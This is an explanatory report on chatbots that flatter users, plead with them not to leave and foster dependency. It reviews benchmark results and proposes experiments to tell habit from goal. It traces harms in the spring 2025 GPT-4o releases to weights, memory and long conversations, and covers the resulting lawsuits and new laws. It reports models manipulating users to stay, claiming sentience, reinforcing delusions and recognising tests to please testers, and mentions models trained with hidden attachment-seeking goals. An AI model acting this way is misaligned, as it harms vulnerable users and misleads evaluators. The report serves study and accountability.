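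Flourish shows that an app doesn't have to produce these farewells, but its result doesn't explain why the others do. In Harvard's *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, De Freitas distinguishes what the technology can do from the incentives of the app built around it. The audit measured the two together, including any instructions each company had written.

### Tests of user retention

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also tested general-purpose models for similar behaviour, using 660 prompts meant to bring out manipulative design and other models to judge the replies. Across 14 models, most of them from 2024, it found "user retention" in 77 percent of the relevant cases, ranging from 41 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 percent for Llama 3 70B. But it defined retention as encouraging a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. A model that answers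 a lonely user's request for a friend with "of course I'll be your friend" would fail, whether or not the reply made the user stay longer. The prompts also invited such answers, so the 77 percent figure does not estimate how often they occur in ordinary use.

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring engagement in realistic conversations. They took messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, rewrote some of them, and checked models' replies against nine requirements. One requirement forbids engagement hooks, defined as tactics that prolong the conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependency beyond what the user asked for. The other eight cover behaviors such as flattery and pretending to have a human life. Across all nine requirements, Grok-3 failed 67.3 percent of the checks and Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8 percent, the lowest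 rate of 26 models. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6 percent. Grok-4.7 had the best score even though Musk had reportedly promoted "user active seconds" at xAI, which makes Grok, so a company's usage targets do not reliably predict how its model will behave on this test.

Huang and colleagues also varied how much Claude Opus 4.6 could reason before it replied. The model broke 30.8 percent of the checks without reasoning and between 30.9 and 31.6 percent with it. If the model had been using its reasoning to plan how to keep people engaged, more reasoning might have changed the rate. This is only slight evidence for habit, because the result covers one model and combines all nine requirements, and a model can also make such a calculation without writing it down.

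*CompanionSafe* (2026) includes a test for companions that coercively stop a user from leaving. In one scenario, a drained customer asks a bartender to close the tab and not to talk them into staying. Because the user states this wish explicitly, a failure is easier to recognize than in DarkBench.

All these tests count how often a chatbot gives a certain type of reply, and a high rate could equally reflect a habit or a goal. Even the longer conversations in EUDAIMONIA can't distinguish the two, because the user's next message always comes from the original transcript, regardless of what the tested model wrote. In the logs of real chats that Moore and colleagues analysed, conversations went on more than 50 percent longer after the chatbot had misrepresented itself as sentient. Even if the claim itself held people's attention, the chatbot may not have made it for that purpose.

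### An experiment that would separate habit from goal

A better experiment would change what keeps the user talking, give the model this information, and test whether its tactics change. If researchers tell a chatbot that a user leaves when it pleads, it may stop pleading because the user seems to dislike it, rather than to keep the user talking. Researchers therefore need to vary separately whether the user likes pleas and whether the user stays after them. The table gives invented rates of pleading for three kinds of chatbot.

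| What the model learns about the user | Habit | Tries to please | Tries to keep the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes pleas and stays after them | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Likes pleas but leaves anyway | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| Dislikes pleas but stays after them | 40% | 10% | 70% |
| Dislikes pleas and leaves | 40% | 10% | 10% |

The main comparison is the average for the two rows in which the user stays minus the average for the two in which the user leaves. This difference is zero for the habit and for the chatbot that tries to please the user, and 60 points for the chatbot that tries to keep the user talking. With about 190 conversations per row, researchers would usually detect a ten-point difference.

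Two more tests would make the result more convincing. In the first, pleas and flattery both drive the user away, and only something unexpected, such as blunt criticism of their poetry, keeps them. A chatbot that pursues engagement should start criticizing the poetry, which a habit of flattery would not make it do. The second applies Ward and colleagues' test by making the user certain to stay, for example because the session can't close for another hour. If the chatbot was pleading in order to keep the user, it should stop.

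The hard part is getting the model to believe all this. Højmark and colleagues avoided putting their false claims in the prompt, because a model may disbelieve them or, as they saw with GPT-5.5, recognize the test and do what it thinks the tester wants. Researchers could apply their method directly by training one copy of a chatbot on invented documents in which users stay longer after a plea, and another copy on documents in which users leave for good. They would have to compare the two copies with each other rather than with the original, since training on either set of documents can have other effects. In the earlier version of o3, both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably by drawing attention to honesty. The method also changes the weights, so strictly speaking it tests a modified version of the chatbot that people use.

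Alternatively, simulated users could behave in the new way from the start, and the model would have to notice this itself. That would be closer to real use, but a model that kept pleading might just be bad at learning from reactions in its context. Several models were bad at this when researchers gave them false scores.

A negative result would mean little unless the same experiment could detect a chatbot that does have the goal. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with deliberately hidden behaviours, includes a suitable one, trained to want users to become attached and to steer conversations that way. Anyone using it would first have to check that it does so reliably, because *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models and found that only 7 showed their intended behaviour in more than half of the relevant tests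 and clearly more often than an ordinary model.

No public study appears to have run such an experiment on user retention. The o3 experiment is the closest, but it concerned graders. A model's written reasoning can't substitute for an experiment on retention, because it may not reflect what produced the reply.

Evidence from inside the models is equally limited. Coalson, Fang and Hong (2026), in *Asking Forever*, found that four unmodified models finished simple tasks in about one turn, and that artificially strengthening an internal pattern linked to clarifying questions made conversations much longer. But a model can have such a pattern without representing whether the user will stay. Stronger evidence would come from finding a model's internal prediction that the user is about to leave, altering it, and checking whether the model's farewell changes.

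## How to tell which mechanism caused a harm, and what removes it

An investigator can often trace a harmful reply to its source without determining whether the chatbot was pursuing engagement. The possible sources differ in which users they affect, how quickly they take effect, and whether restoring an earlier model stops the harm.

| Source of the harm | Who meets it | How soon | Do averages reveal it? | After the company restores earlier weights |
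|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general habit in the weights | Everyone using that version | From the first message | Yes, if somebody measures the habit | It ends, unless the earlier version has it too |
| Learned targeting | The few users whose context contains the clue | As soon as the clue appears | Rarely | It ends, on the same condition |
| Serving-time scoring | Everyone whose posts or replies pass through the scorer | From the first page or reply | Yes, in a comparison with the scorer off | It continues, because the scorer is separate |
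| Drift in a long conversation | Mostly heavy users | After dozens or hundreds of messages | Not in tests of single messages | The old replies remain in any open chat |
| A misleading memory | Users with a mistaken belief on file | From the next chat | Rarely, because most requests don't touch the belief | The note remains |

The April 2025 version of GPT-4o fits the first row, since complaints began right after the rollout. The harms in the last two rows can persist after a company updates the model. If the gardener's chat about magnets is still open when the company releases better weights, the old flattery stays in the new model's context as its own earlier replies. The note about her discovery also stays in memory until somebody corrects it.

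### Changing one component at a time

A single harmful reply may have been due to chance, so the investigator first recreates the situation, with the same weights, instructions, memories, conversation and any scorer, and generates the reply again perhaps a hundred times. The share of harmful replies is the baseline. The investigator then changes one component, generates another hundred replies and compares the share of harmful ones with the baseline.

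Sending the user's last message in a fresh conversation, with memory still on, removes the influence of the earlier chat. If the share of harmful replies falls, say from 60 to 20 percent, the earlier messages contributed. But a last message such as "so should I do it?" means little by itself, and a fresh chat lacks facts that a good adviser would need. A fairer test keeps the user's messages and replaces the chatbot's earlier replies with candid ones. This measures how much of the problem came from the chatbot's earlier flattery.

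Switching memory off while keeping the conversation measures what the stored notes add. Giving the same context to an earlier version of the model tests the weights. If the earlier version does better, something went wrong in training or in the choice of release, but the test can't show which. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the company's records of which reward signals it used and which candidate versions it rejected.

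If the system scores candidates, the investigator can turn the scorer off and show the first candidate instead of the highest-scoring one. For a feed, the investigator can show items in chronological order, or keep the same ranking with one coefficient set to zero. A general assistant probably has no such scorer.

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) in effect combined two of these tests. In a 116-turn chat with GPT-5, a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe the world is a computer simulation. The team then gave five models the same 12 worrying messages from Lee, such as one about stopping his psychiatric medication. Each message came with none of the chat, the first 50 turns or all of it. Human coders scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3.

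GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 and then 2.12 as the history grew. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 with no history, and its scores did not change significantly with longer histories. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had low risk scores overall, and longer histories made them do more to protect Lee, for example by challenging the delusion or suggesting outside help.

In a fresh-conversation test, Grok's replies would thus seem to come mostly from its weights and GPT-4o's mostly from the conversation. But GPT-5.2 became safer after reading the same conversation, so the text was dangerous only in combination with certain weights. Each average comes from one reply to each of 12 messages, so small differences are unreliable, but the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 is large.

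Outsiders can rarely change just one component. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half on the ChatGPT website and half through the API, the developer interface. They chose the API versions that OpenAI offers for evaluating how the website's models behave. GPT-4o still showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, and it referred the simulated user to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way.

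The API version of GPT-5 also changed over time. In August 2025 it produced about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. An outsider who tries to change only the model may therefore also change the instructions or filters, or pick up an unannounced update. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test memory at all.

Learned targeting is the hardest source to find. If 2 percent of users are gameable and three quarters of their conversations turn harmful, the overall rate is only 1.5 percent, so a test that measures only the average rate can easily miss the targeting.

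Replaying an affected user's own chat reveals the harm, but the investigator may then blame the wrong component. Suppose training on ratings has taught the model to respond harmfully when a stored note describes the user as dependent on the chatbot. Switching memory off removes the note and stops the harm, so the investigator may conclude that memory caused it. To identify the role of training, the investigator has to keep the note and swap in weights from before the training on ratings. Changing only the note's description of the user, as Williams and colleagues did in their experiments, confirms that this description triggers the response.

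### A harm that two causes share

Suppose a company updates its chatbot's weights and adds a memory feature in the same spring. Researchers later measure how often the chatbot gives sycophantic replies to the same requests with the old and new weights, each with and without memory. The rates in this example are invented.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 20% | 30% |
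| New weights | 35% | 60% |

With the old weights, memory adds 10 points. Without memory, the new weights add 15. If these effects simply added up, the rate with both changes would be 45 percent. It is 60 percent, so 15 points belong to the combination and to neither cause alone:

60 − 35 − 30 + 20 = 15

This could happen if the new weights made the model defer more to whatever its notes said about the user.

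A before-and-after comparison attributes the shared 15 points to whichever change comes second. If memory arrives first, the rate goes from 20 to 30 and then to 60 percent, so memory seems to add 10 points and the new weights 30. If the new weights arrive first, they seem to add 15 points and memory 25. The remedies overlap by the same 15 points. Switching memory off removes 25 points and restoring the old weights removes 30, but doing both removes only 40.

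The 15-point figure assumes that separate effects add up in percentage points. If each change multiplied the odds of a sycophantic reply, the two together would be expected to produce sycophantic replies about 48 percent of the time, leaving 12 extra points from combining them. About 60 conversations in each of two cells would usually be enough to detect memory's 25-point effect under the new weights, but detecting the extra 15 points from combining the changes would take about 290 in each of the four cells.

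### The spring of 2025

OpenAI released GG, a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, in ChatGPT in late March 2025. On April 10 it expanded ChatGPT's memory so it could draw on all of a user's past chats. OpenAI released HH, an even more flattering version, on April 24 and 25, and began restoring GG on April 28.

Many people who had a crisis involving ChatGPT, or whose partner had one, point to its memory feature as a cause. Futurism describes two men whose wives had come to believe in a spiritual world inside ChatGPT. When the men spoke by phone, they realized that both marriages had started to break down after the April memory update. A machine learning researcher who was obsessed with ChatGPT for about six months said that it kept returning to painful moments from his childhood in an abusive religious community, and he could think of no explanation except long-term memory. Another user mentioned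 his divorce while planning a trip, and ChatGPT kept bringing it up in unrelated chats for months.

These accounts are good evidence of where the personal material came from. Neither the shared weights nor an empty new chat contains a man's divorce, so it almost certainly came from memory. Pulipaka and colleagues call this cross-domain leakage, and found that the median model did it in 53 percent of test cases designed to provoke it. The accounts are weaker evidence of why ChatGPT responded to such material with flattery or mysticism, which could have come from the weights, the memory or both.

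The dates alone don't show which mechanism caused a harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March OpenAI's leaders received an influx of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The April upgrade can't have caused those feelings, though the older list of saved notes might have contributed. A crisis that began in mid-April would have started with GG and the larger memory, and might have continued with HH.

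People may also remember April 10 because it is easy to find. Altman announced the memory upgrade and said he had long been excited about it, whereas OpenAI concedes that it did not proactively announce the HH update. The two husbands had connected over similar stories, so their agreement is less surprising than agreement between two random people would be. Futurism itself reports that former users also blame HH.

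Nicholls and colleagues tested the original GPT-4o from May 2024 and found that it was already vulnerable to long delusional conversations. But reports of such delusions were infrequent until about a year later, after updates had made the model more sycophantic. The researchers think the timing hints that the updates contributed, but note that greater attention could also explain the surge in reports.

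OpenAI could settle much of this by running the same requests through three sets of weights (a version from before late March, GG and HH), each with the old and the new memory. With permission, it could use affected users' chats and the notes that ChatGPT inserted at the time. OpenAI's records from before April 24 would also provide a partial test if GG's weights stayed the same. If sycophancy jumped on April 10 among people who received the larger memory, but not among others, memory would be the likely cause.

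Crises are harder to compare than flattering replies because they are much rarer. After GPT-5's release in August, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Detecting a rise from 0.07 to 0.09 percent would take about 310,000 users in each group, which is feasible for OpenAI but not for outside researchers. People who switch memory off probably also differ in other ways from those who keep it on. The best comparison would be between users who received the upgrade at different times for reasons unrelated to their behaviour, but OpenAI has not published one.

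### Remedies for each source

Removing a habit in the weights requires different reward signals and stricter release rules, such as the ones OpenAI promised after withdrawing HH. These rules catch only the problems testers look for. To catch targeting, testers need to include test users who sound gullible or desperate for approval, and a bad result for one such group has to be enough to stop a release, even if the average result is good.

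A company can look for drift by testing models on long histories, as Moore and colleagues did, preferably with memory switched on. Training can also reduce drift. In the conversations with Lee, the safer models often used the relationship built up in the chat to support their intervention. They took responsibility for earlier mistakes so that the change of course wouldn't feel like a betrayal. A simpler remedy is for users to start a new chat, but this works less well if memory carries the same beliefs over.

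Deleting or withholding memories removes some of their benefit, so Pulipaka and colleagues also tried changing the instructions for using them. Across five models, an instruction to ignore memories by default reduced failures but also made the models miss helpful memories. The best compromise came from software that repeatedly rewrote the instructions based on why earlier replies had failed. The resulting instructions told models to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat a user's beliefs or opinions as fact. A model that followed them could still remember that the gardener believes in magnets without telling her that they work.

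None of this helps when a ranking causes the harm. The company has to change the ranking's coefficients or offer a feed that doesn't select posts according to the user's past behaviour. The simplest such feed is chronological. In the 2023 audit of Twitter, the chronological feed contained less anger than the ranked one, but a chronological feed still includes any angry posts from accounts the user follows.

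### What the lawsuits claim

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, in separate but coordinated cases (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June. The states' main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. That charge doesn't depend on the mechanism, because a promise of safety can be false whether the harm came from the model's weights or its memory.

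The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and increase engagement. This argument is weaker, because training a chatbot on users' approval can make it flatter them even if nobody meant to keep them using it longer. OpenAI's records of why it chose HH, which brought more users back each day, would be better evidence.

Private plaintiffs have filed many more suits, and California's courts are handling a large group of them together as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. Some suits name several mechanisms. According to Futurism, the family of Austin Gordon, who died by suicide, argues that GPT-4o stored information across conversations "in order to create deeper intimacy". Their complaint lists memory, sycophancy and humanlike design as features that made the product more dangerous.

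Naming the features together could matter in court. Plaintiffs in American civil cases generally have to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. In the two-by-two example, 60 of every 100 replies are sycophantic with the new weights and memory. If removing a cause never makes a candid reply sycophantic, removing memory would have prevented 25 of the 60, or 42 percent, and restoring the old weights would have prevented 30, or 50 percent. Neither change is more likely than not to have caused a given sycophantic reply. Undoing both would have prevented 40, or 67 percent. A claim against the whole product could therefore succeed where a claim against memory alone would fail, although a real case would depend on one person's chats, not on average rates.

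OpenAI has sometimes attributed harm to the user's own actions. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, it denied the allegations and argued that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. A user's messages shape the replies, but the model's weights determine how it responds to those messages, as the different replies to Lee illustrate.

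The company has also pointed to its newer models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes an October 2026 suit over the death of Bowen Wan, who allegedly stopped taking her epilepsy medication on a schedule GPT-4o gave her. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued. Retiring a model protects later users but doesn't determine who was responsible for earlier harm. The allegations remain unproven, and the eight states' cases have barely begun.

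Litigation over feeds is further along. In August 2026, Meta settled with 47 states for up to $17.1 billion and agreed to change its platform to protect young users.

### What the new laws regulate

California and New York both passed laws in 2026 that reach several of these mechanisms, mostly for minors.

| What the law reaches | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and releases | Risk assessment before a company offers a new or substantially modified companion chatbot | No flattery or sycophancy toward minors, whatever its source |
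| Long conversations | By default, children get one hour at a time and two hours a day | Reminders at least every three hours, for users of any age, that a companion isn't human |
| Memory | Off by default for children, with some exceptions from age 16 | No use of a minor's personal or health information from earlier sessions |
| Feeds | No personalized feeds, autoplay or infinite scroll for under-16s | Personalized feeds for under-18s only with parental consent |

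Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's measures on September 10. The chatbot law, known as Adam's Law, mainly regulates how companies prepare chatbots for release and children's default settings. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, only a parent or guardian can change those settings, and companies that don't check ages must give every user the protections required for children.

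In the two-by-two example, switching memory off removes 25 points of sycophancy with the new weights but only 10 with the old ones. California's memory rule would therefore help most when a company has released a bad model. The time limits would reduce drift less if a child could continue the same long chat the next day. A separate California law, described in Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*, allows penalties of up to $1 million per child against social media companies whose negligence harms children. It applies to the harm itself and doesn't single out ranking or any other feature.

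Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's chatbot law on October 28, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law bans certain kinds of output, so the state doesn't have to show whether a flattering reply came from training, the conversation or memory. But it doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, a policy analyst asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

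The bill text published by the New York State Senate also bars chatbots from using personal matters that a minor disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. Because the ban already covers all previous sessions, the twelve-hour limit matters only when a single session lasts longer than that. The bill therefore restricts what a chatbot can use from earlier in a very long conversation, as well as what it can use from past ones. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State calls the limit arbitrary and warns that it would interfere with useful functions such as remembering account preferences.

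The law forbids optimizing engagement in ways that override a chatbot's safety guardrails, which is the closest it comes to banning the pursuit of engagement. The Business Council calls this wording vague and circular. It is also unclear whether the state would have to prove that the chatbot was optimizing for engagement during the conversation, or only that its replies increased engagement.

Violations can cost up to $25,000 each, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*. A court can also make a company delete illegally gathered data and any model built from it. Deleting the model would remove any disposition in its weights, such as a tendency to flatter learned from ratings, but this remedy would not apply if the company had collected the ratings lawfully.
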